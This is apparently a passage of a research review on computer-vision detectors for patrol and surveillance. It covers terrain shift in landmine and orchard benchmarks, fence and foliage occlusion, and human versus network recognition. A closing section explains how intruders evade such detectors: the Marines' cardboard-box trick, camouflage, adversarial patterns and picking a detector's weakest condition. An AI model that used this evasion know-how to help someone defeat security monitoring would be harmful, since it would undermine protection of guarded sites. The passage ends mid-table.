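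| YOLOv8 | 5 | 85–89 | 31–49 | 79–83% | 26–42% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 86–90 | 24–48 | 78–84% | 19–37% |
| RT-DETR | 2 | 79–81 | 19–22 | 70–75% | 18–22% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest score in the model family. Scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers set each detector's threshold using Italian pictures and then kept it fixed, much as a patrol operator would.

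Results in Italy were a poor guide to which detector would work best in the United States. The small YOLOv12 had the highest mAP in Italy, 90.8, and missed 15% of the mines there, but it missed 60% in the United States. The large RF-DETR scored slightly below YOLOv12 in Italy and far above it in the United States, where its mAP was 79.9, but its miss rate still rose from about 20% to 33%.

Precision often held up better than recall. In the most extreme case, the largest D-FINE model's precision rose from 91% to 98% while its recall fell from 76% to 36%. A guard who judged it only by its alarms would think it had improved. But the comparison makes precision look better than it should, because about 81% of the American pictures contain a mine, against 27% in the Italian test, so the detectors had fewer empty pictures on which to raise false alarms.

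YOLO-Worldv2 is an *open-vocabulary* detector, which means it learned to match image regions to words and can look for a class that a user types in. Despite this broad training, it did only about as well on new terrain as the ordinary YOLO models. However, the researchers tested only a version they had retrained on the Italian mines, and did not test how well the model finds mines from a typed description alone.

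### Why RF-DETR held up best

Lekhak and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but their results rule out some simple explanations. Model size doesn't explain the differences between detectors, because the smaller RF-DETR, with about 32 million parameters, scored 60 in the United States, ahead of YOLO models twice its size. The transformer design doesn't explain them, since RT-DETR is also a transformer and came last. Higher resolution isn't the reason either, because RF-DETR ran at a lower resolution than the YOLO models.

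RF-DETR's feature extractor, DINOv2, is a more likely explanation. It learned general visual features without human labels, and such features may depend less on the scenery of one country. But Faster R-CNN came second with an ordinary extractor, so DINOv2 cannot be the full explanation.

The training settings are another possible cause. The YOLO families, YOLO-Worldv2 and RT-DETR all ran in one software framework with the same base learning rate, 0.01, and none of them scored above 53 in the United States. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network. Faster R-CNN used half that rate and RF-DETR a hundredth of it, with different optimizers. The lower rates may have preserved more of what these two networks had learned before training on Italian fields. This is a guess, and D-FINE's middling results at low rates fit it only loosely. The researchers also trained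 each model only once, and results varied a good deal within families, so small differences in the table mean little.

Changing the background can also make RF-DETR miss objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the backgrounds behind COCO objects, misses rose by 184% for RF-DETR and by 227% for Faster R-CNN, the two families that did best on the American mines. An operator who buys RF-DETR because of the landmine results should not assume that it solves the terrain problem.

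Labeling errors can also make a detector look worse in new terrain than it is. In the benchmark's first version, the labels for the two kinds of mine were swapped in the American pictures. Five YOLOv8 models trained on the old labels averaged an mAP of 10 in the United States. When the researchers rescored the same predictions with corrected labels, the average rose to 35. The swapped labels had caused about 25 points of the apparent failure. A real gap remained after the correction, but a surprisingly bad result at a new site is a reason to check the labels first.

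### People among oranges and apples

The landmine test changes both the object and the place. An older study of people in orchards, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017), is closer to patrol work. The researchers drove a tractor through an orange grove in Florida and a pickup truck through an apple orchard in Pennsylvania, and labeled people in 76,662 pictures. At the time, nearly all public pictures for detecting people from vehicles came from city streets.

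Orchards differ from streets in ways that can make people easier or harder to detect. The background is mostly green and brown, so clothing often stands out by color. But the foliage is finely textured and moves in the wind, branches and weeds hide parts of people, and workers crouch, climb ladders and bend over.

The researchers trained the same detector on different sets of pictures and tested each version in both orchards. The figures are detection rates in percent, averaged over several IoU cut-offs and false-alarm rates.

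| Training pictures | Tested among oranges | Tested among apples |
|---|---|---|
| Orange grove only | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Apple orchard only | 41.9 | 61.1 |
| Both orchards | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Both orchards and city streets | 56.5 | 62.9 |

Detectors trained in one orchard and tested in the other scored 10 points lower among the oranges and 18 points lower among the apples than detectors trained and tested in the same orchard, even though both places have rows of fruit trees and the object is always a person. Training on both orchards gave better results than training only on the one used for testing. The combined set was also larger, so some of that gain may come from quantity rather than variety. But more data did not always help, since extra data from city streets slightly lowered the results in both orchards.

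Part of the loss can come from postures that were rare in the training pictures, rather than from unfamiliar trees. People falling, lying down or standing on ladders made up about a sixth of the apple pictures but only a seventeenth of the orange ones. On these poses, the detector trained among oranges scored 13.0, while the one trained among apples scored 37.6.

The study also shows why designers let detectors use the background. For the smallest people, about 20 pixels high, surroundings filled up to 99% of the window this detector examined. Pezzementi and colleagues argue that so few pixels could be a person in dark clothes or a random pattern, and that the context helps the detector decide. Their detector scored 47.6 on small people, compared with 30.3 for the better of two leading street detectors, although other differences in design may have contributed. Because the background is a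 large part of the evidence for a distant person, a detector that ignored it might do better in unfamiliar terrain but worse everywhere else.

### Does finding an object transfer better than naming it?

Most of the alarming figures concern *classification*, which means identifying an animal's species, whereas a patrol mainly needs to detect that something is there. There is good evidence that new terrain harms detection less than classification. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, error at new locations rose by about 30% for detection and by 115% to 140% for classification. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of Canadian park cameras in which classification accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones, and calls finding the animal the comparatively easy part.

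Wildlife researchers have designed their tools around this difference. MegaDetector looks for any animal, person or vehicle and leaves the species to a separate classifier. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that an early version had an average precision for animals between 0.885 and 0.988 on pictures from six regions of Idaho. It did well on pictures with snow, although none of its training pictures from camera traps had contained any.

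The best recent test partly supports the objection. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) compared models on 31,131 pictures of animals from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. MegaDetector, which was trained on millions of pictures from many projects, found an animal in 98.4% of them. Two YOLO detectors trained on a regional African collection of roughly 50,000 pictures, none from the test sites, found one in only 76.6% and 75.5%. One of them missed the animal in 847 pictures of spotted hyenas, which are fairly conspicuous. SpeciesNet, a worldwide system that relies on MegaDetector, found an animal in 97.7% of pictures but gave a species name in only 57%.

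Detection can transfer very well, but it can also fail on a quarter of the pictures. The most likely reason for the difference is the breadth of the training pictures, since both kinds of detector were tested on the same animals in the same places. But the YOLO models also had to learn to find and name 34 kinds of animal at once, and they worked at half the resolution, although one did worse when Fergus doubled it. The test has no results for the YOLO models at their own training sites, so some of their misses may have nothing to do with new terrain. Any box in a picture also counted as a find, even one around a bush. The check for overlapping pictures covered the regional collection, so it is less certain that every site was new to MegaDetector.

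The landmine results suggest that broad early training is not enough. Nearly all of the 35 detectors were first trained on large general image collections such as COCO, and most still lost nearly half of their mAP or more after retraining on Italian fields. The training images for the task itself probably need to be varied.

Patrol footage is also harder in some respects than camera-trap images. Nearby movement triggers a camera trap, so the animal is often large in the frame, while an intruder on a hillside may be 20 pixels high and hardly moving. A detector on a border camera will therefore probably perform worse than MegaDetector's published figures, even if its training was equally broad.

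New terrain can also cause misses indirectly. In Idaho, MegaDetector mistook some branches and rocks for animals, possibly because it had not learned them as background. The researchers removed these false alarms by deleting boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames in a row. That works for rocks, but a patrol system with the same filter would also delete the boxes around a person lying still.

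## Why is an object behind a fence harder to detect than one half hidden by a wall?

The share of a person that is hidden is a poor guide to how hard they are to detect. A waist-high garden wall hides half of someone standing behind it but leaves the head, arms and torso in one piece. A fence of thin bars may hide only a fifth of the person, but it divides the visible part into narrow strips.

The wall causes partial occlusion, which leaves at least one large connected part of the object in view, while the fence causes fragmented occlusion. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder (2020) explain in *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection* that when an object is behind leaves, which also cause fragmented occlusion, a camera gets no clear view of even the smallest part that would identify it.

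The boundary between these two kinds of occlusion is gradual, and researchers draw it differently. *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection* (2022) sorts objects in COCO photographs by whether the visible area is in one piece. This rule is easy to automate, but it groups a car behind some horses with a car behind a hedge, even though the parts of the car visible between the horses may be large enough to recognize.

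Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, instead measure "diffuseness", the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbors that do not belong to the occluder. Take a checkerboard whose dark squares are $n$ pixels wide, and count four neighbors per pixel. Each dark square has $n^2$ pixels and so $4n^2$ neighbors, of which $4n$ lie outside the square. The diffuseness is

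$$\frac{4n}{4n^2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Squares one pixel wide score 1 and squares 16 pixels wide score 0.06, though both boards hide exactly half the picture.

### What bars do to the picture

A fence's bars cut up every part of an object that a detector could recognize. A detector trained on ordinary photographs has learned mostly from whole heads, shoulders and legs. Some of these stay whole when a wall half hides a person, but a fence leaves only strips of each visible.

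The bars also add long, straight, evenly spaced edges, often with strong contrast. The early filters in a network respond to edges and textures, so the fence can produce a stronger response than the clothing behind it. Regular patterns cause problems for other software too. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) filmed a moving car through a garden fence. The repeating slats probably misled the algorithm meant to find the car's motion.

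Finally, the bars mix fence and person within each small patch that the network processes. Many current networks first cut the picture into square patches, for example 4 by 4 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, or 250 patches. If a wall hides the lower half, 120 patches show only the person, 120 show only wall, and the 10 along the top of the wall show both.

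Suppose the wall is replaced with upright bars, 1 cm wide and 5 cm apart, directly in front of the person. At this size one pixel covers about 1.75 cm, so the bars are roughly half a pixel wide and three pixels apart. The fence hides only 20% of the person, but all 250 patches contain part of a bar as well as part of the person.

The result depends on where the fence stands. If it is at a fifth of the person's distance from the camera, the bars look five times as large, nearly 3 pixels wide and 14 apart. The share of patches that touch a bar is the bar width plus the patch width, divided by the spacing, or about 48%. So about half the patches contain no bar, although the bars still hide 20% of the person. A camera close to the fence should therefore do better than a distant one, at least if it can focus beyond the bars.

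This count covers only the first step. Later layers combine patches and could in principle learn to discount the bars, but they would probably need many training pictures of fences.

### The view along a fence

A fence that is easy to see through from the front can look solid from the side. Suppose it has upright round bars of width $w$, and $p$ is the distance from the center of one bar to the center of the next. A camera looks at it from an angle $\theta$ away from head-on. From this angle the bars appear closer together, with a spacing of $p\cos\theta$, but a round bar looks equally wide from every side. The share of the scene that remains visible is therefore

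$$1 - \frac{w}{p\cos\theta}.$$

The table uses $w = 1$ cm and $p = 5$ cm. A square mesh adds horizontal wires of the same width and spacing. These hide the same share of the view at any sideways viewing angle, so they multiply the visible share by 0.8. The last column is for a robot driving parallel to the fence, 2 m in front of it, past a person standing 3 m behind it.

| Angle from head-on | Apparent gap between bars | Visible through bars | Visible through mesh | Person's distance ahead of robot |
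|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 cm | 80% | 64% | 0 m |
| 45° | 2.5 cm | 72% | 57% | 5.0 m |
| 60° | 1.5 cm | 60% | 48% | 8.7 m |
| 70° | 0.7 cm | 42% | 33% | 13.7 m |
| 75° | 0.3 cm | 23% | 18% | 18.7 m |

At about 78°, the gaps between the bars appear to close completely, so the robot's camera cannot see the person at all until they are less than 24.5 m ahead. At 75°, the gaps appear only 3 mm wide, far less than a pixel covers at the scale used above. The camera therefore records a fence faintly tinted by whatever is behind it, rather than separate strips of the person.

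The direction of the camera matters as much as the fence. A camera that points straight ahead with a 90° field of view sees the fence only at angles of 45° or more from head-on. At a speed of 1 m per second, the person above is at least 60% visible for less than four seconds before leaving the frame. A camera that points sideways would see the same person head-on and 80% visible. A fixed camera on a corner post that points along the fence has the worst view, which doesn't improve with time.

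A thin, flat slat looks narrower from the side, unlike a round bar. The spacing between slats appears to narrow in the same proportion, so the visible share of the object hardly changes until the slat's depth starts to block the view. Two fences that hide the same amount from the front can therefore differ greatly at 60°, and a test with the camera facing the fence would not show the difference.

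### How well people and networks recognize hidden objects

A network may be less accurate on a partly hidden object because the network is weak, or because the picture no longer holds enough information for anyone to identify the object. Researchers use people's performance to distinguish between these explanations. If people can still name the object, the picture holds enough information.

An early comparison of people and neural networks, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019), used 500 pictures of vehicles with two to four unrelated objects pasted over each. In most of the pictures, the objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle. The 25 participants were right 93.3% of the time. The best standard network, VGG16, was right 62.6% of the time, down from 94.7% without the pasted objects.

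However, the people's score is inflated because the researchers excluded 5,359 of their 25,000 answers. People could type any name, and the excluded answers fitted either none of the five vehicle classes or more than one. If all of these had counted as wrong, people would have scored about 73%. The networks had to choose one of the five classes, so none of their answers could be excluded this way.

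Kassaw and colleagues ran a broader comparison using more recent networks. They cropped 88,000 pictures of single objects from videos, in 23 classes that are mostly animals, and sorted them by how much of the object was behind other things in the scene (none, up to half, or more than half). They trained the networks only on unobstructed pictures. Twenty people each labeled 200 pictures from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded the two people who did worst compared with others on the same pictures.

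| Accuracy | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

Swin and DeiT are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information across them. The other three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The Swin and DeiT rows show the versions that did best on heavily hidden objects, which were trained on pictures blended or spliced together. A network designed to handle occlusion came last in the full comparison, at 44% on heavily hidden objects.

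Swin stayed within about three points of people. ResNet-50 was 21 points behind people on heavily hidden objects, but it was already 19 points behind on unobstructed ones. Between unobstructed and heavily hidden objects, people's scores fell 15 points, while Swin's and ResNet-50's each fell about 17. The networks that did better on hidden objects did so mainly because they were better at recognizing objects in general.

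These figures overstate how well a patrol system would do. The pictures shown to people excluded blurred images and objects smaller than 10,000 pixels. That would exclude a person in a box of 40 by 100 pixels, who covers at most 4,000. On the full test set, which includes small and blurred objects, Swin's accuracy on objects more than half hidden was 60%, compared with 77% on the pictures people saw. The networks also received pictures already cropped around the object. A detector has to find the object first, and this test doesn't measure how often it would fail to do so.

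### Grids against solid boxes

The small gap between people and Swin widened when the covering was broken up into lines or grids. Kassaw and colleagues drew gray solid boxes, grids, horizontal lines and slanting lines over unobstructed pictures. Each pattern hid the same share of the object, in steps up to 70–90%. At the higher levels, Swin did nearly as well as people when boxes hid the object, but fell well behind when lines or grids did. The researchers put the difference between boxes and lines at about 9 percentage points at the highest level.

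In another test they varied only the size of the pieces. They covered pictures with regular patterns of squares 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, hiding 25%, 50% or 75% of each picture. Squares of up to 4 pixels lowered Swin's performance much more than people's. Swin and people did about equally well with 16-pixel squares.

A possible explanation is that Swin typically divides images into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A large square covers some patches completely and leaves others clear, so the network can ignore the covered ones, but small squares cover part of every patch. The researchers found a matching pattern inside a related network, Vision Transformer, which gave high weight to the visible parts of the object when the squares were large and less weight as the squares shrank.

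Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why Swin failed on gray grids, because it had never trained on gray 16-pixel squares either, and those did little extra harm. The evidence is still limited, since each of the two tests used just five people and about 250 pictures, and Swin was the only network compared with the people.

No real fence appears in either test. Kassaw and colleagues justify the drawn grids by an earlier result, that artificial occluders rank networks much as real ones do. They ranked 14 versions of the networks behind real occluders, behind four kinds of box (white, black, noisy and zebra-striped) and behind pasted objects. They then measured the agreement among these six rankings with Friedman's statistic,

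$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar r_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $n = 6$ is the number of rankings, $k = 14$ the number of networks and $\bar r_j$ the average rank of network $j$. If all six rankings were identical, $Q$ would be $n(k-1) = 78$. It was 71.0 with up to half the object hidden and 65.5 with more, so the agreement was strong.

This supports using artificial boxes to choose between networks, though the rankings don't always match those from real occluders. Vision Transformer ranked eighth when real occluders hid up to half the object, but last with every artificial kind. Tests with artificial occluders also overstate how well networks perform with real ones. With more than half the object hidden, the best version of Swin scored 60% behind real occluders and 73% to 79% behind artificial ones. The comparison included no grids or lines, so it doesn't show whether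 networks would rank the same behind a drawn grid as behind a real fence.

### People behind trees on a forest border

The study closest to patrol work, and one of the oldest, is Pegoraro and Pflugfelder's on surveillance of Europe's "green borders", the stretches that run through forest and open country. They recorded three videos of people among trees, labeled 33,933 boxes in 18,360 frames, and graded the occlusion in each box as none, slight, moderate or heavy.

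They tested three detectors of the time: Faster R-CNN, YOLO and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object pixel by pixel. They also trained a version of Mask R-CNN on COCO pictures of people with artificial trees in front. They made the trees by cutting 14 trunks out of their forest pictures and adding branches and leaves at random. They removed the pixels covered by the trees from each person's outline, so the training labels marked only the visible parts.

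The artificial trees made no significant difference in detecting people in full view, but they clearly improved detection of people who were slightly or moderately hidden. No detector was reliable when people were moderately hidden, though, and all of them failed when people were heavily hidden. The trunks also came from the test videos, so training with trees from another forest might have improved detection somewhat less.

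The study also found that the usual scoring works poorly for people behind foliage. In one example, the detector drew a box around the visible part of a person, but the box's overlap (IoU) with the true box around the whole body was about 0.2, too low to count as a detection. In other cases, the detector drew one box around a head and another around the body, but standard scoring accepts only one box per person.

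Pegoraro and Pflugfelder therefore changed the test. For each person, they cut out the largest surrounding region that contained nobody else, ran the detector on it, and counted any detection as a success. They measured false alarms on 45,340 regions without people. This test is closer to what a guard needs, but it is lenient, since a box around a bush in the right region counts as finding the person.

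At the heavy level, the people labeling the videos often couldn't tell where a body began and ended, so they couldn't draw an accurate box around it. Anyone they overlooked is also missing from the recall calculation, so published recall behind dense foliage is probably too high.

### What newer tests put in front of the object

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 use solid objects to block the view or don't report how fragmented the view was. But some remove parts of an object without adding bars, which separates the effect of the missing parts from the effect of the bars.

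Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reduced pictures of everyday objects to scattered fragments of their outlines, with no occluder. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories. With only 35% of the fragments left, they were still right half the time. Most of the more than 1,000 networks tested barely beat guessing. The amount of training data (correlation 0.81) predicted a network's score much better than its design did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, came close to human accuracy.

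This suggests that a model can learn to assemble an object from pieces through scale alone. It doesn't show that the same model would find a person behind a fence, where it must also separate the pieces from the bars. The models that can assemble objects from pieces are also large, and a patrol robot that processes 30 frames a second normally runs a much smaller model.

Missing parts alone are enough to make an older model fail. Pflugfelder and colleagues placed a cartoon ape behind random triangles that imitate foliage and match the gray background. They had CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, choose among 24 captions. It failed once the triangles hid more than about 30% of the ape, and at about 90% it was right 2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With an image combined from many video frames, it was right 70% of the time. The version they used reads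 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so even fairly large triangles would appear in most of them. CLIP also failed to rank "human figure" first for a real person walking behind foliage in a park.

*Vision-language models*, which answer questions about pictures in words, seem to handle grids fairly well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine of them on multiple-choice questions with 49 kinds of image damage, including a grid mask, a solid block in the center and blocks in random places. It lists the five most harmful kinds for each model. On questions about everyday pictures, the mildest grid was on the list for five models and lowered their scores by 1 to 3 percentage points, while the mildest random blocks were on the list for two. At the strongest setting, the grid was on no model's list, but the central block was on three and lowered one model's score by 9 points.

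This is evidence against the idea that fragments are always worse. The task probably explains much of the difference. A model can still answer a question about the main subject of a picture through a grid, because the subject is large and the answer options provide hints, whereas a block in the center may cover the subject entirely. A person 100 pixels tall behind a mesh is much harder to detect, and the benchmark doesn't include such a case.

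Two other tests of such models involve no fences. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 models questions about military satellite pictures with random areas masked. Gemini 3 Flash answered 83% correctly, GPT-4o 82% and the newer GPT-5.4 only 61%. The results don't include scores for the same questions with unmasked pictures, so we can't tell how much of the error the masks caused. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) asked 22 models to judge the occlusion itself, for example whether something hides an object and how much of it. People did far better, and many models did no better than chance at the basic task of identifying occlusion.

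Solid objects can also make detectors fail if they hide enough of the target. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested two detectors, Grounding DINO and OWLv2, and the segmentation model SAM 3 on a robot's view of a particular can among other objects. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident detections were on the right can. Clutter was part of the problem, since Grounding DINO tended to draw a box around the whole cluster even when the can was in full view.

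Real leaves don't always make detection harder than solid objects do, either. *YOLOv11-Litchi* (2025) counted missed litchi fruit in drone pictures of orchards. The standard YOLOv11s missed 18.7% of the fruit behind leaves or branches and 19.4% of the fruit behind other fruit, and the two rates also differed by less than two percentage points for three other detectors. But a large piece of a litchi usually stays visible behind a single leaf, so many of the foliage cases are probably partial occlusion. The paper doesn't group the fruit by how much of each was hidden or how many pieces stayed visible.

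Other detection benchmarks have the same gap. Wu, Moemeni and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Occluded Object Detection*, varied how much of an indoor object was hidden, where, and by what, but not how finely the occluder divided it. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO family, calls severe occlusion an unsolved problem even for the latest versions and recommends reporting results by the share of the object hidden. This would be better than a single mAP figure, but the person behind the bars in the example above would still be counted as "20% hidden", the same as somebody whose feet are behind a curb. To measure a fence's effect, a test would also have to record the size of the visible pieces and the camera angle.

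## How do people who want to stay hidden benefit from these gaps?

In most of the tests described so far, nobody was trying to hide. The animals and orchard workers entered the camera's blind spots only by chance, but someone who wants to get past a patrol can choose where, when and how to approach. In the best-known example, eight US Marines approached a sensor during a test and it detected none of them.

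### Eight Marines and a sensor

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst, recounts how Marines tested a system designed to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. His source is Phil Root, who managed the program developing it, Squad X, at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes how Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win.

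PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* quotes Scharre's account at length. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind the branches of a fir tree. All eight Marines got past it. According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect only people walking.

Anecdotes about failed detectors deserve some suspicion. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces a famous one, about a network that learned to recognize the time of day instead of tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened. The Squad X story has better support because it comes from a named official who ran the program. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad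 X Core Technologies. That fits DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015), which announced contracts with nine organizations and listed "autonomous threat detection" among the aims. The spokesperson had not read the book and neither confirmed nor disputed the score. The press reports all rely on the same passage in the book, so they add no independent evidence.

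Nobody gives a date for the game, but it probably took place between December 2015, when DARPA awarded the first contracts, and the first test of the follow-up program, which DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes.

The published account omits most technical details, including the model, sensor type, alarm threshold and false alarm rate. It describes how only five of the eight Marines approached. It also doesn't mention whether the system detected anyone who walked up without a trick that day. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the tricks helped, and Scharre's explanation remains plausible but untested.

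The number of trials is small too. If a system detects a share $r$ of such approaches, it misses eight independent ones in a row with probability $(1-r)^8$. This stays above 5% for any $r$ up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31.$$

The two Marines under the box made one approach together, and the two who somersaulted may have done the same. There were therefore perhaps six separate approaches, which raises the upper limit on recall to 0.39. Recall in the game was low for these approaches, but not necessarily zero.

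The story is also old. The spokesperson said that the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a much harder environment, but gave no figures. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the earlier result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023. The story is a poor guide to the recall of current detectors, but it is better evidence of how quickly people can find an approach that the training data did not cover.

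### What each kind of hiding requires

The Marines did not need to know how the model worked. Whether an intruder needs to know this depends on the kind of hiding, and people often treat four different kinds as one.

*Accidental occlusion* is unintentional, as when a walker passes behind a hedge. In *Baseline Assessment of Object Detection Models on Partially Occluded Objects*, Jefferson (2022) measured its effect for the US Army using a standard set of photographs. Faster R-CNN's average precision for people was 84% when unobstructed and 77% when partly hidden. For boats it fell from 64% to 11%. Jefferson suggests that the model may still detect partly hidden people well because their parts are easy to recognize. A fence probably reduces that advantage.

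*Ordinary concealment* is the deliberate use of cover, posture or disguise, as in the Marines' tricks. It requires no knowledge of the model, though it helps to guess correctly what the training pictures left out. Tricks that work against a detector can be useless against a person. Any guard watching the traffic circle would have noticed a cardboard box moving across it, but a detector whose only class is "person" has no label for a moving box.

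*Camouflage* makes someone resemble their surroundings in color and texture. The wearer needs to know the terrain but not how the detection model works. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) illustrates why camouflage is hard to detect. At a fine scale, the pattern blends into the background. Smoothing the image suppresses the pattern and exposes a difference in tone between body and background, but further smoothing erases the outline, so no single scale reveals everything. Camouflage made for human eyes can also work on software. In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, Root describes another Squad X experiment, in which AI on drones tried to identify Marines in various camouflage uniforms. Some uniforms worked well, but the interview gives no detection rates.

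*Computed patterns*, which researchers call adversarial, are markings found by a computer search to change a model's output. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?* gives the example of patterned eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition, although a human would easily identify the wearer. Only this kind depends on knowledge of a model, and the model need not be the one in the camera. In a Fortune (2017) report on an attack on Google's image recognition, the researcher Anish Athalye said that similar tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had also made errors. He speculated that most other companies' software would too, because the systems are so alike. These examples involved image-recognition tools, not patrol cameras. A person only 20 pixels high in a patrol camera's image would show little of any pattern.

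Keeping the model secret therefore offers some protection against computed patterns, and hardly any against the other three.

### How well do detectors find camouflaged objects?

Most camouflage research uses pictures of animals. One branch adapts ordinary detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and the other trains specialized models to trace the hidden object's outline.

*Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested box detectors on three collections of camouflage pictures. The two largest are COD10K-D, with 68 classes and 4,000 test pictures, and NC4K-D, with 37 classes and 1,227 test pictures. The mAP columns average over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than the single 0.5 cut-off in the last column.

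| Detector | mAP, COD10K-D | mAP, NC4K-D | mAP at IoU 0.5, COD10K-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-L | 3.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.0 |
| YOLOv8-L | 9.7 | 23.5 | 16.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-L | 32.1 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 58.7 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| The same, with the paper's training method | 60.6 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

Scores vary widely between detectors. A larger feature extractor alone nearly quadrupled Faster R-CNN's score on COD10K-D, and Grounding DINO, which was trained on a huge number of pictures paired with text, did far better still. The paper's proposed training method added only about two points. An operator with a small, fast detector should expect results closer to the weakest in the table than the strongest.

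These scores require a detector to get both the location and the species right, but a patrol needs only the location. When Xin and colleagues ignored species, even the weakest Faster R-CNN scored 95.7% for localization, and they concluded that the main problem is classification. However, they caution that a detector's candidate regions also cover conspicuous parts of the background. A box around the hidden animal is of little use if the detector can't tell it from the boxes around bushes. Miller and colleagues found much the same weakness in ordinary photographs.

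The outline-tracing models have improved steadily. They are commonly scored with the structure measure, which compares the predicted outline with the true one and has a maximum of 1. *LAD-COD* (2026) reports scores on COD10K of 0.776 for a 2020 model and 0.883 for a 2023 model, and *COD10K-C* (2026) puts the best models close to 0.90.

However, nearly all of this work used test pictures that contained a hidden object. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) added 1,000 empty scenes and 2,000 pictures of objects in plain view. Two leading models reported a camouflaged object in about 95% of the empty scenes and in all of the plain-view pictures. They had learned to locate hidden objects but not to detect whether one was present.

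Training on empty scenes helped a great deal. The new model by Chen and colleagues correctly identified 93% of the pictures with camouflaged objects and raised a false alarm on 5% of the empty ones. But it is far from ready for a patrol. At 30 frames a second, a 5% rate comes to 43,200 false alarms per eight-hour shift. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more camouflaged objects.

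Poor images lower the scores further. Drones and moving robots routinely produce moderate motion blur, which may lower a model's Dice score from 0.73 to 0.55, according to *COD10K-C*. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their sum.

There is less evidence about people and vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 pictures of military vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. Most are close-ups from the internet in which the vehicle is still clearly visible, so the difficulty is telling vehicle types apart. Photographers seldom publish pictures of vehicles too well hidden to see, so any collection from the internet will be biased toward visible ones.

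The closest recent figures on detecting people come from search and rescue, where the missing person wants to be found. In *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), the largest YOLOv5 model had an average precision of 0.978 in general scenes and 0.536 in a simulated rescue scene, although an IoU of only 0.2 counted as a match. The smallest model scored 0.506 in the rescue scene, so using a larger model hardly helped. If a detector does this much worse when nobody is hiding from it, a determined intruder should be able to evade it even more easily.

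### Average recall and the recall an intruder faces

All of these scores are averages over a fixed set of pictures. Suppose a tester sorts approaches to a site into conditions, such as "across the car park at noon" or "along the hedge at dusk". Let $r_i$ be the share of approaches that the system detects under condition $i$, and $p_i$ the share of all approaches made under it. Overall recall is then

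$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i.$$

For people who wander in by accident, the shares $p_i$ depend on things like the weather and the position of the paths, but someone trying to stay hidden chooses these shares. If they know which condition the system handles worst, they can enter only under that condition, which reduces $R$ to the lowest $r_i$.

Take 20 equally common conditions, 19 with a recall of 0.99 and one with 0.20. Average recall is

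$$\frac{19 \times 0.99 + 0.20}{20} \approx 0.95,$$

which would look good in a brochure. Yet someone who finds the weak condition faces a recall of 0.20 and gets through four times out of five. Real sites fall somewhere in between, depending on how many intruders know about the weak condition. The others in this table spread evenly over all 20.

| Intruders who use the weak condition on purpose | Recall | Missed per 1,000 |
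|---|---|---|
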